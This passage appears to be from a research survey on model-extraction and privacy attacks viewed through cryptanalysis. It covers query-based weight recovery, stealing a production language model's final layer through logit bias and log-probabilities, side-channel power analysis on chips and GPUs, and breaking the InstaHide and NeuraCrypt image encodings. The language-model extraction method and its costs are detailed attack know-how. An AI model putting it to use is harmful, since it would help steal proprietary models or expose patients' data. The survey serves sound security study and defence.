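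The attack recovered none of the first-layer signatures in the six protected networks with the original test, but recovered all of them with SimBreak, with a relative error of at most about one part in five million. The networks each had 784 inputs and one output. Four had two hidden layers, of 8, 16, 32 or 64 neurons each, one had three hidden layers of 16 neurons, and one had eight hidden layers of 16. The largest network contained about 54,000 weights.

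The experiment restored one stage of the attack. Wu and colleagues did not report recovering the signs, the later layers or a functionally equivalent copy of any of the six networks. An attacker could probably extract at least the shallower networks, because the recommended version of the defence leaves the later layers unprotected and none of these networks has a layer wider than the one before it. Confirming this would require a complete attack.

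## Extracting parts of language models

Most of the networks in the previous two sections were small image classifiers, whereas commercial language models are large transformers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists five reasons why the attacks on ReLU networks do not carry over to them. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so an attacker can't change the input by a tiny amount to measure a slope. Its activation functions are not ReLUs. It contains components the attacks can't handle, such as attention, which combines information from different tokens. It is orders of magnitude larger than any network the attacks have recovered, and its outputs have limited precision.

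Researchers have instead tried to recover one component at a time. They have recovered the final layer from commercial models, but attention and feed-forward layers only under much more artificial conditions.

### The final layer

A transformer turns a prompt $x$ into a list of $h$ numbers, the hidden state $g(x)$. The number $h$ is the model's width. The final layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $W$ that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token:

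$$z = W g(x), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. The LLaMA models, for example, have 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

Suppose a model has five tokens and a width of two, with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An attacker sends three prompts, whose hidden states happen to be (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 5). The attacker sees only the logits, one column per prompt:

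$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 & 5 \\ 2 & 1 & 5 \\ 3 & 4 & 10 \\ 0 & 5 & 5 \\ -1 & 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The third column equals twice the first plus the second. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two columns, because its hidden state contains only two numbers. The matrix therefore has two independent columns, so its rank is two, which is the model's width. With a real model, the attacker sends random prompts until new answers stop increasing the rank.

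Rounding makes every column look slightly independent of the others, so the attacker calculates the singular values of $Q$, which measure how much the answers vary in each independent direction. These values drop sharply after the last real direction. For five of six models with public weights, Carlini and colleagues found the width to within one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, which they traced to the model effectively using only 757 dimensions.

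The same answers reveal the final layer. In the example, the first two columns of $Q$ equal $WG$, where

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

contains the first two hidden states. The attacker doesn't know $G$ and can't work it out from the logits, since a model with final layer $WG$ and hidden states $G^{-1}g(x)$ would give exactly the same answers. In a ReLU network, only the order and scale of the neurons remain unknown. Here a whole $h \times h$ matrix does. Carlini and colleagues proved that no set of queries can determine $W$ exactly if the transformer has residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

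They suggest a possible way to narrow down $G$. Providers often store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, and probably only one choice of $G$ would turn the recovered matrix into values of that form. Finding it is NP-hard in general, and they note that similar problems underlie a class of public-key ciphers, but this doesn't mean that every instance is hard.

A further comparison, added here, helps explain why the final layer is weak. An attacker could break AES without its S-box by solving linear equations. The final layer is also linear, and the softmax after it is easy to undo with logarithms.

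### Getting the logits from a commercial service

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned all the logits. OpenAI's service returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let users steer what a model wrote by adding a bias of between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens.

An attacker can use the bias to make the service show unlikely tokens. In the example, the logits for the first prompt are 1, 2, 3, 0 and −1. A bias of 10 raises the fifth token's logit to 9, so if the service shows only the top two tokens, it shows the fifth and the third, whose logit is 3. Softmax subtracts the same amount from both logits to give the log-probabilities, which therefore also differ by 6. The attacker subtracts the bias and learns that the fifth token's original logit is 4 below the third's. If the service shows five tokens, the attacker uses one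 as the reference and learns four logits per query.

Hiding the log-probabilities does not stop the attack if users can set biases. The attacker can adjust a token's bias until the token just becomes the model's first choice, much as a hard-label attacker searches for a decision boundary. The best version of this method recovered logits to 18 bits of precision with 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 23 bits and 0.25 queries per logit when the top five log-probabilities were visible.

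With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tested the attack on five models available on 1 January 2024. OpenAI confirmed that the five widths they recovered were correct but asked them not to publish two of them.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
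| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports full extractions of the final layer only for ada and babbage. After the researchers adjusted for the unknown matrix $G$, the typical error in a weight was below 0.0007. They then deleted the data. For the other three models, they only estimated the cost of extraction, to keep the weights secure.

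Google's PaLM-2 service had the same weakness. After the researchers reported it, both companies changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested refusing queries that combine a bias with log-probabilities, since the attack costs about ten times as much when the two can't be used together. They had also suggested disguising the width by adding dimensions filled with random noise, which made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024.

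These were the first precise weights that anyone had extracted from a deployed transformer, but they were a small part of the model. In the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA, for example, the final layer has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, just under 2 percent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer. They also saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer before it, because the rest of the model is non-linear.

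### Learning attention from queries

Attention is one of the non-linear parts. In its simplest form, with a single head, it gives a token with vector $x_i$ the score $x_i^\top W q$, where $q$ is the last token's vector. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the numbers $x_i^\top v$. The attacker wants to find the matrix $W$ (which no longer denotes the final layer) and the vector $v$.

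Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, proved that $d^2 + d$ queries are enough to recover both exactly if $v$ is not zero, where $d$ is the length of each input vector. Their attacker can submit any sequence of real vectors and receives the exact output.

The method is easiest to follow when $d = 1$, so that each token is a single number and $W$ is a number $w$. A sequence with one token gives that token all the weight, so the input 1 returns $v$. Suppose it returns 3. The attacker then submits the sequence (2, 1), whose scores are $2w$ and $w$. If the first token's weight is $\alpha$, the output is

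$$3\big(2\alpha + (1 - \alpha)\big) = 3(1 + \alpha), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w}}.$$

An output of 5.4 means $\alpha$ is 0.8, so $w = \ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$. With longer vectors, each two-token query gives one linear equation in a column of $W$.

A small error in the output can cause a large error in the attacker's estimate of $W$. For example, a weight of 0.999 corresponds to a score difference of 6.9, and a weight of 0.9999 to one of 9.2. Bhattamishra and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing vectors that keep the weights between about 0.38 and 0.62. They prove that the method tolerates small errors, given limits on the sizes of $W$ and $v$.

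They also show how to handle a ReLU layer that follows the attention, provided the layer has no biases. The attacker submits a sequence and then the same sequence with every sign reversed. This doesn't change the attention scores, because each score is a product of two token vectors, but it reverses the signs of the ReLU layer's inputs. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(u) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-u) = u$, subtracting the second output from the first removes the ReLU and leaves a linear function of the attention output.

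Most transformers use several attention heads in each layer and combine their outputs. If two heads have the same $W$, the output depends on their $v$ vectors only through the sum, so no query can separate them. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) treats such heads as one and shows how to recover all the heads that remain.

Their attacker submits one altered token followed by $m$ copies of an ordinary token, and subtracts the output for the ordinary token alone. The result is

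$$R(m) = \sum_{h} \frac{c_h r_h}{m + r_h},$$

where $h$ now numbers the heads, $r_h$ depends on head $h$'s matrix and $c_h$ on its vector. As more copies dilute the altered token, each head's contribution fades at its own rate. For two heads with $r = 1$, $c = 2$ and $r = 3$, $c = -1$, the formula gives

$$R(m) = \frac{2}{m + 1} - \frac{3}{m + 3}.$$

The values for one to four copies are about 0.250, 0.067, 0 and −0.029. If these values are exact, they determine all four unknown numbers. Further queries that use sums of the chosen vectors show which results belong to the same head.

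Kim and Kim tested the method on attention layers with random weights. With outputs calculated to 180 digits, it recovered every head in every test. The largest tests, with eight heads and vectors of length 128, had 132,096 unknown numbers and took 524,273 queries.

They then rounded the outputs to 64-bit precision, or about 16 digits. With vectors of length three, the method succeeded in 99 of 100 tests for two heads, one of 100 for four heads and none for eight. The attacker's calculations still used high precision, so the rounded outputs alone caused the failures. The 2020 attack on ReLU networks succeeded with 64-bit outputs, but this method failed at that precision on layers far smaller than those in any commercial model.

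### Curvature in place of creases

After attention, each transformer block passes the vectors through a feed-forward network, typically with two layers. These networks contain a large share of the model's weights. Many use smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU, so they lack the critical points that reveal a ReLU neuron's weights. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, whose tests with rounded outputs are described in the previous section, uses the curvature of the output instead.

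Curvature describes how the slopes change as the inputs change. For a network with several inputs, it is a matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian. A neuron with weights (1, 2) contributes a multiple of the first matrix below, and a neuron with weights (1, −1) a multiple of the second. Each entry is the product of two weights:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

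The attacker can measure only mixtures of these matrices. Two outputs of the same network mix them in different proportions, for instance

$$H_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 5 \\ 5 & 7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

To separate the neurons, the attacker looks for a combination in which one of them cancels out. The remaining matrix then has rank one, so its second row is a multiple of its first. Apart from scaling, only two combinations have this property:

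$$H_1 + H_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 6 \\ 6 & 12 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H_2 - 2H_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -3 & 3 \\ 3 & -3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Their rows are proportional to (1, 2) and (1, −1), which are the two neurons' weights up to scale and sign.

The targets in the experiments were parts of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, three with GELU and three with SiLU. They had 64 inputs and 128 neurons, too many to separate this way. The attacker made 8,193 queries around a single point. Each query returned all 64 outputs, so the same queries gave the curvature of every output. The attacker combined these curvatures into 16 matrices, then used a numerical search to find 128 directions that together explained the matrices.

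The attack recovered approximate directions for most of the neurons. The average cosine between a recovered direction and the true one was 0.92 for GELU and 0.94 for SiLU, where 1 is a perfect match. A cosine of 0.92 corresponds to an angle of about 23 degrees, so this is much less precise than the recovery of ReLU weights in 2020. With only four matrices, the search could find directions that fitted the measurements well, but none of them reached a cosine of 0.90 with the true ones.

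The attacker kept the recovered directions fixed and used another 12,000 queries to fit the feed-forward network's remaining weights. The researchers then replaced only that network in the original model with the copy. The resulting model gave the same label as the original on about 93 percent of images with GELU and 95 percent with SiLU.

The attacker must also be able to submit vectors directly to one feed-forward network inside the model and read its raw outputs, and must already know the activation function and the number of neurons. The paper suggests that this could happen when a company runs different parts of a model on different systems. An ordinary customer who types prompts has no such access. Many recent language models use gated feed-forward networks such as SwiGLU, which multiply the outputs of two sets of weights. The paper leaves these to future work.

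### The distance to a whole model

An attacker can't simply combine these results. Someone who has extracted a model's final layer can calculate the hidden state for any prompt from its logits, up to the unknown matrix $G$. Similarly, a codebreaker who has found the last round key of a cipher can undo that round and attack the rest (this comparison is also the report's own). But to extract attention and feed-forward layers with the attacks above, the attacker must control the vectors that enter the layer. A customer controls only the input tokens, whose effects pass through many other layers before they reach a middle one.

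The number of queries may be a smaller obstacle. At its best, the 2020 attack used about 30 queries per weight. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights would take about 210 billion queries, or roughly a million dollars at the price per query in the gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct test. The true cost would probably be much higher, because deeper networks needed more queries per weight. But no published method can recover the weights of a whole transformer from such queries, regardless of budget.

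The limits that cryptography places on learning algorithms also apply to deep ReLU networks. In *Lecture 19*, notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, Ozer and Yun (2026) point out that a carefully designed network with only a few layers can compute a pseudorandom function and reveal nothing extra when an attacker submits inputs that aren't whole numbers. Like the earlier theorems, this result offers little protection to a model trained in the ordinary way.

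An attacker may not need the weights, because they can instead train another model on the original's answers, which is called distillation. Distillation works with ordinary text and doesn't require any knowledge of the model's internal layers. Carlini and colleagues left open whether attacks like theirs threaten companies more than distillation does.

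## Power measurements: why methods for ciphers do poorly on networks

Many companies put trained models inside products such as cameras, drones and cars. A buyer can query the model, as in the extraction attacks described so far, but can also measure the hardware while it computes. A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers it processes, so the measurements reveal something about the intermediate values of a calculation, which are hidden from the attacker in the usual attack models. Cryptographers call such a source of information a side channel, and since the 1990s they have used side channels to extract keys from smart cards and other devices.

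### Finding a key one byte at a time

The standard method is correlation power analysis. Before its first round, AES combines each byte of the plaintext with a byte of the key using XOR, which gives a 1 wherever two bits differ. It then looks up the result in a table called the S-box. Each output byte depends on one byte of the key, so an attacker has only 256 possible values to test.

The attacker records the device's power use, called a trace, for each of several known plaintexts. For every possible value of a key byte, the attacker calculates the S-box outputs and predicts the power use they imply, commonly by assuming that power rises with the Hamming weight, the number of 1s in the output's binary form. The attacker keeps the value whose predictions correlate best with the traces.

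Suppose the first bytes of four plaintexts are 0, 2, 4 and 7, and the power readings are 41, 61, 50 and 40. Three of the 256 guesses give these results:

| Guess for the key byte | Predicted Hamming weights | Correlation with the readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 6, 5, 4 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 5, 6, 5, 6 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 6, 4, 6, 5 | −0.64 |

The guess 0 fits far better than the others. Repeating the process for all 16 bytes of a 128-bit key takes 4,096 guesses, instead of the $2^{128}$ needed to try every whole key.

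### From key bytes to weights

In *CSI NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) applied the same method to neural networks. The attacker knows an input $x$, guesses a weight $w$, and predicts the Hamming weight of the product $xw$. They called this a known-plaintext attack because random inputs are enough.

The researchers ran networks on two small processors, opened the chip package and held an electromagnetic probe close to it. The traces it recorded revealed the architecture. Individual neurons appeared as repeated patterns, and the activation functions took different amounts of time. On one processor, a ReLU took about 6 microseconds and a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, took about 189 microseconds.

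The recovered networks were almost as accurate as the originals. For a network with four hidden layers of 200 neurons each, trained on MNIST, accuracy fell from 98.16 to 98.15 percent. For a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and recovered from about 50,000 traces, it fell from 78.47 to 78.11 percent.

*CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, also describes the reverse attack, in which the attacker knows the weights and recovers the input. The weights then act as known plaintexts and the input as the key. A network multiplies each input by many weights in turn, so a single trace contains many measurements of the same secret. About 20 multiplications were enough to recover an input reliably.

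Graphics processors (GPUs) are harder targets because they perform many calculations at once. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, attacked GPUs made for devices such as robots and cameras. They used the fact that a chip can't add up a long list of products in one step. It keeps a running total, or partial sum:

$$s_j = s_{j-1} + w_j x_j.$$

An attacker who knows the earlier weights can calculate $s_{j-1}$, guess $w_j$, and predict how the new total $s_j$ will affect the signal. The attacker can base this prediction on the Hamming distance, the number of bits that change when $s_j$ replaces $s_{j-1}$, instead of the Hamming weight. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) compares the partial sum to the S-box output in AES, because both depend on a known input and a small piece of the secret.

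The BarraCUDA attack needed up to 20 million traces, and collecting them took ten days on one of the devices. Finding each 16-bit weight then took about six minutes. At that rate, 11 million weights would take about 125 years on one machine, although an attacker could divide the work among many. The experiments recovered weights from only the first two layers, and the network's weights were random rather than trained.

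*Kraken* extended the method to Tensor Cores, the specialised GPU units that do most of the multiplication in large models. It modelled the energy use of a whole group of 32 parallel calculations and combined several partial sums that depend on the same weight. The paper also reports detecting signals through glass, a metre from a GPU running a language model, but describes this work as exploratory.

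Defences against these attacks also come from cryptography. Batina and colleagues suggested masking each value with a fresh random number, or shuffling the order of the multiplications so that the attacker doesn't know which part of a trace belongs to which weight. Both methods slow the network down. *BlackJack* (2023) proposed doing the shuffling in hardware.

### Testing the comparison without noise

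Batina and colleagues expected the effort their attack required to grow only in proportion to the size of the network, and they argued that weights can be easier targets than keys. Mohammed Qaiss and colleagues tested the comparison with ciphers in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* and reached a conclusion much less favourable to the attacker.

They gave their simulated attacker unrealistically good traces, which contained the exact Hamming weight or Hamming distance of every partial sum, with no noise. Their main target was a trained CIFAR-10 classifier with eight layers and about 550,000 weights. The attack recovered the weights in order and used each one to find the next, so mistakes could carry over to later weights. Earlier researchers had often avoided this problem. *Double Strike* (2026), for example, tested each weight on the assumption that the attacker already knew all the previous ones.

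Under these conditions, recovering a full AES key took fewer than ten traces. Even 150,000 traces were not enough to recover the network exactly, and some weights in the deeper layers were still wrong.

Qaiss and colleagues also counted the traces needed for an approximate copy that classified images about as accurately as the original:

| Network | Layers | Weights | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
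| Main target | 8 | About 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million | More than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18, both standard image classifiers, have similar numbers of weights, which suggests that depth matters more than size. Qaiss and colleagues concluded that the number of traces needed grows exponentially with depth. Their sample was only three networks, and the attack on ResNet-18 never succeeded, but the layers of VGG-11 showed the same pattern. The second layer took 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000.

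This doesn't necessarily contradict the arithmetic in *CSI NN*. Batina and colleagues counted the correlations an attacker has to calculate, and that number can grow in proportion to the network's size while the number of traces needed grows much faster.

Power analysis works better on AES than on networks partly because of where the secret values are used. With a 128-bit key, AES combines the key itself with the plaintext before the first round, so an attacker who recovers those bytes has the whole key. Each layer of a network has new weights, so the attacker has to continue through the last layer. In the simulation, the first layer was also the easiest to recover exactly.

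### Weak mixing and shrinking variety

A good cipher spreads a small change across many bits, a design goal called the avalanche effect. The S-box inputs 0 and 1 differ in one bit, but their outputs differ in five of eight. A slightly wrong key guess therefore gives very different predictions from the right one, and a few traces are enough to rule it out. Networks mostly multiply and add, so a slightly wrong guess for a weight gives a slightly wrong sum, which often has nearly the same bits as the correct sum.

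Correlation power analysis also needs varied data. As with queries, an attacker can't learn a weight whose input is always zero. Ciphers keep their data looking random from one round to the next, but values in a classifier's deeper layers tend to vary less because the classifier has to reduce thousands of different pictures to a few labels.

This makes two habits from cryptography misleading. First, cryptographers usually test attacks on random keys, but networks with random weights behave differently from trained ones. In one simulated network, with weights between −5 and 5, the values grew too large for the number format to store. In another, with the small random weights that developers use to begin training, they shrank towards zero. In both, the attack failed completely from the fourth or fifth layer onwards.

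Cryptographers also tend to use random inputs, but real images worked better against the trained network, especially in deeper layers, probably because they produce more varied values there.

Qaiss and colleagues found a partial remedy for convolutional layers. Their attacker can observe a kernel on any patch of the image and picks the patch whose inputs vary most across the traces. With 40,000 traces, the attack on VGG-11 failed when the attacker always used the same patch but succeeded when the attacker could choose the patch.

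### How rounding hides a weight

Ciphers avoid rounding, but many networks use FP16, a 16-bit floating-point format that rounds coarsely because it has only 11 significant binary digits. The gaps between the numbers it can store widen as the numbers get larger. They are about 0.0005 between 0.5 and 1, and 0.0078125 between 8 and 16.

Suppose the running total is 8, the next input is 1 and its weight is 0.5, so the new total is 8.5. With the next larger FP16 weight, 0.50048828125, the exact total would be 8.50048828125, which rounds to 8.5, the closest number FP16 can store. The same happens for 25 different FP16 weights, from 0.49609375 to 0.50390625. The chip stores the same bits for each of them, so an attacker can't tell them apart even with a perfect measurement of the total.

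A trace with a smaller running total might let an attacker tell the weights apart. If the total is 0.25, the first two weights give 0.75 and 0.75048828125, and FP16 can store both. But totals tend to grow as the network adds more products. Qaiss and colleagues compared each correct weight with the neighbouring value that was harder to distinguish from it. The two gave the same total for about half the inputs at the second weight in a sum, and the proportion approached 100 percent at later positions.

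Weak mixing and rounding reinforce each other, because a small change in a weight mostly affects the last few digits of the product, and rounding discards those digits.

### Adding realistic noise

Even a little noise greatly increased the number of traces the attack needed. The Hamming distance between two 16-bit values is at most 16. When random noise had a standard deviation of 4 on this scale, making an approximate copy of the eight-layer network took about 200,000 traces instead of 5,000. With a standard deviation of 8, it took about 400,000, and with 16, even 800,000 were not enough.

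Real measurements of a GPU are much noisier. Qaiss and colleagues could not read the noise level directly from the BarraCUDA data, so they estimated it by finding the level at which their simulation had a similar success rate, a standard deviation of 850. In this test, the network had random weights and the attacker received the correct earlier values at every step. With 12.24 million traces, the attack recovered about 86 percent of the weights in the first layer and 76 percent in the second.

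They then used a trained network of the same type, EfficientNet-B0, and let mistakes carry over. With the same noise and number of traces, the attack recovered 33.9 percent of the 864 weights in the first layer and 1.74 percent of those in the second.

The noise estimate is indirect and comes from one kind of GPU. The small processors in *CSI NN* gave much clearer signals, and the convolutional network in that study used 8-bit fixed-point numbers, which avoid the rounding problem described above. Qaiss and colleagues did not determine whether networks that use integers are easier to attack. Their results therefore cast doubt on whether deep FP16 networks can be extracted from GPUs, but do not rule out the earlier attacks on small devices.

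### When a rough copy is enough

Small errors in recovered weights often matter little, unlike errors in a key. In one of Batina and colleagues' tests, the attack returned 0.890625 for a weight of 0.89. The error made little practical difference, although the result looked like a failure.

This tolerance let Qaiss and colleagues make a working copy of a network that they could not recover exactly. Rounding makes the exact weight hard to find, but it also makes small errors harmless. When they changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, the error usually disappeared from the running total within a few additions. ReLUs also remove small errors in negative numbers, because they turn every negative number into zero.

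Errors in the sign of a weight matter more. If all the inputs to a neuron are positive, changing the sign of its first weight changes only the sign bit of each product. The Hamming weight then shifts by the same amount in every trace, and correlation ignores constant shifts, so it can't distinguish the two signs. Sign errors of this kind in the last layer made some copies consistently misclassify one class of images. An attacker can find and correct them with a few labelled images per class.

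The approximate copies were also useful for finding adversarial examples. In the noise-free simulation, examples made with a copy built from 5,000 traces worked against the original network about as often as examples made with white-box access.

An attacker may not need every layer. Qaiss and colleagues kept the early layers they had recovered and trained the rest from scratch. The more layers they had recovered, the fewer labelled images they needed to match the original's accuracy, and the better the resulting adversarial examples worked against it. The attacker can tell where to stop because, once the extraction begins to fail, the best guess for each weight no longer stands out clearly from the others.

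## Known input-output pairs and the breaking of learned encodings

The attackers in the last four sections mostly wanted a network's weights, but others want the data that go into it. A hospital, for example, might want outside researchers to train a classifier on its patients' X-rays without seeing the images. One proposal, called instance encoding, is to scramble each image so that people can't recognise it but a network can still learn from it.

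Cryptographic terms apply here almost literally. The original image is the plaintext, the scrambled image is the ciphertext, and the secret random choices used to scramble it are the key. The main difference is that the network has to learn from the scrambled images without decrypting them, whereas the recipient of an ordinary ciphertext decrypts it first.

### Mixing images and flipping signs

Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *InstaHide*, proposed a lightweight encryption method for training images. It blends two private images with several public ones, using random weights that add up to 1, and then flips the signs of randomly chosen pixels. (The pixel values are centred on zero, so some are negative to begin with.) For private images $x_1$ and $x_2$ and public images $p_1, \dots, p_{k-2}$, the encoding is

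$$\tilde{x} = \sigma \circ \left(\lambda_1 x_1 + \lambda_2 x_2 + \lambda_3 p_1 + \cdots + \lambda_k p_{k-2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is a list of random signs, one for each pixel, and $\circ$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The method also mixes the labels of the two private images, using the same weights. Each pass through the training data uses fresh encodings.

Huang and colleagues call the mixture and the signs a "one-time secret key" because no other encoding reuses them. They modelled the sign flips on an older cryptographic technique that adds random bits to an input. The one-time pad also adds random bits, and it hides the input completely because a 0 and a 1 are each equally likely to come out as 0 or 1. By contrast, a random sign flip turns 0.36 into either 0.36 or −0.36, so the absolute value stays visible. (The comparison with the pad is added here.) Huang and colleagues acknowledged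 in a footnote that the flips amount to keeping only the absolute values.

The mixing therefore had to provide most of the security. Huang and colleagues knew that mixing alone was weak, since two blends that share an image resemble each other more than two that don't. They expected an attack on the full scheme to take about $N^k$ steps, where $N$ is the number of public images, or $10^{36}$ steps for a million public images and $k = 6$. They did not aim for the strength of a cipher such as RSA. They also released a public challenge with 5,000 encodings of 100 private images.

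### Recovering the images from encodings alone

In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) solved the challenge in under an hour. They had no original images, so in cryptographic terms this was a ciphertext-only attack, though they also had the mixed labels and knew how the scheme worked.

They began by taking the absolute value of every pixel, which made the sign flips irrelevant. Next they had to find which encodings shared a private image. They made their own encodings from public datasets and trained a network to recognise pairs with an image in common. This network was right 91 percent of the time, and a second network that compared an encoding with four others from the same group was right 96 percent of the time. That accuracy was enough to sort the encodings into 100 groups, one for each private image.

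The mixed labels revealed most of the weights. A label that is 0.5 "cat" and 0.3 "dog" gives the weights of the two private images. When both images belonged to the same class, the label gave only the sum of their weights, so the attackers guessed that the two weights were equal.

The last step resembles solving linear equations. Suppose a pixel is 0.6 in one private image and 0.2 in another. Leaving out the public images, blends with weights (0.5, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.6) give

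$$0.5a + 0.3b = 0.36, \qquad 0.2a + 0.6b = 0.24,$$

and the only solution is $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$. The public images act as noise in these equations, but each private image appears in about 100 encodings, so much of the noise averages out. The missing signs make the real equations non-linear, and the attackers solved them approximately by gradient descent. They recovered recognisable versions of all 100 images.

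InstaHide's designers had suggested two ways to increase security, and neither helped much. Mixing in more public images made the attack work better, because the sum of many unrelated images behaves more like simple random noise. Releasing only one encoding of each image blocks the sorting step, but Carlini and colleagues devised another attack that works if the attacker has the public images. In a test with three public images in each blend, this attack identified all three 69 percent of the time and could then subtract them.

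They also found that the software drew its random choices from an ordinary random number generator with only $2^{32}$ possible starting values, a kind of flaw that cryptanalysts have exploited for decades. Trying them all took 120 hours of processor time, or a little over an hour on 100 cores, and revealed the signs, the weights and the pairings. A better generator would fix this flaw but not stop the main attack.

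### Encoding images with a secret network

InstaHide uses a new key for every encoding, whereas *NeuraCrypt* (Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues, 2021) proposed a single long-term key, a neural network with random weights that only the hospital knows. The scheme cuts each image into patches and passes every patch through the network, adding a secret vector that depends on the patch's position before the last layer. It then shuffles the encoded patches, in a new order for each image, and the hospital publishes them with the images' diagnostic labels.

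The designers had proved that an ideal version would be perfectly private. It would replace each image with a randomly chosen image with the same label, always using the same replacement for the same original. Nobody can build this without already knowing the label of every possible image, so the designers used random networks as an approximation. They said their proof did not cover these networks and invited others to attack them.

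In the first of their two challenges, the attacker receives a set of original images and their encodings in a different order, and has to match each image to its encoding. Random guessing gets one match right on average. The attacker has more information than in a ciphertext-only attack but less than in a known-plaintext attack.

Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *NeuraCrypt is not private*, matched all 14,643 images correctly in under six hours on one machine. They first generated their own random encoding networks and used them to train a model to judge, from simple statistics such as the average and spread of the values, whether an encoded patch came from a given original patch. The model provided only a weak clue, as it was right at most 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

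An image has 256 patches, so the attackers could combine many such judgements, which raised the accuracy for whole images above 95 percent. This is still too low to pick one image out of thousands, because a test that is wrong 1 percent of the time would accept about 100 wrong images out of 10,000. The first matching was correct for only about 2 percent of the images.

Every image uses the same position vectors, so encoded patches from the same position resemble one another across images. The attackers then used this resemblance to undo the shuffling, which made their comparisons more accurate and raised the share of correct matches to about half. Repeating these steps raised that share further.

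By then the attackers had what amounted to known plaintexts, with some errors. They trained a copy of the secret network on the matched pairs. The network has about 30 million weights, and each pair supplies $256 \times 2{,}048 = 524{,}288$ output values, so about 60 correct pairs contain enough numbers to determine the weights. Training tolerates a fair number of wrong pairs. With the copy, the attackers could encode each original image and look for the closest published encoding. This last stage turned out to be unnecessary for the challenge, but the copy also helps an attacker with any images the hospital encodes later.

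### Whether the attack counts

NeuraCrypt's designers replied, in a statement in the same paper, that their main challenge, the second, remained unsolved. In it, the attacker has only the encodings and other images of the same general kind, and has to recover the secret network. They considered this the realistic case, since someone who already has the original X-rays has no reason to attack the encodings.

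Carlini and colleagues answered that cryptographers would not accept this defence for a cipher. Cryptographers expect a cipher to withstand chosen-plaintext attacks, partly because attacks improve and a chosen-plaintext attack can often be turned into one that needs less access. A patient could also obtain a known plaintext by having a scan and asking for a copy. A hospital can't withdraw a published dataset, so an attack discovered ten years later would still expose the patients.

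They also argued that the second challenge measures the wrong thing. A scheme could publish each image unaltered, followed by a long random tag computed with a secret function. An attacker could see every image but would still fail the challenge under its scoring rules, because nobody can predict the tags of new images. The designers said, however, that recovering the original images would also count as a solution.

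The attack shows that NeuraCrypt falls well short of its designers' ideal, under which an attacker could not match images to encodings at all. But it did not reconstruct any X-rays from encodings alone, whereas the attack on InstaHide had reconstructed images that way. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that they could not carry out such a ciphertext-only attack on NeuraCrypt.

### Training a decoder on known pairs

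When an attacker does have matched pairs, the standard method is to train a network to turn encodings back into originals. For $N$ pairs of an encoding $x'_i$ and its original $x_i$, training looks for the decoder $M$ that minimises the average error:

$$\min_{M} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert M(x'_i) - x_i \rVert.$$

This is ordinary supervised learning, in keeping with the match between known plaintexts and random examples. The attacker never has to identify the key.

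Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested their own scheme this way in *Recoverable Privacy-Preserving Image Classification through Noise-like Adversarial Examples*. The scheme uses a secret key to generate random noise, then adjusts the noise until an existing classifier gives it the same label as the private image. An encoder network combines the adjusted noise and the private image into an image that looks like noise but still gets the right label. Someone with the key can regenerate the noise and recover the private image almost perfectly.

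For the attack, they gave a U-Net, a type of network often used to transform images, 500 pairs of encoded and original face pictures. They reported that it could "hardly" reconstruct recognisable faces from new encodings. Their evidence was sample pictures, with no numerical score.

This is weak evidence of security, because it shows only that one decoder failed with one fairly small set of pairs. Someone who also had the encoder could make any number of pairs using random keys, much as the people who attacked InstaHide and NeuraCrypt made their own training data.

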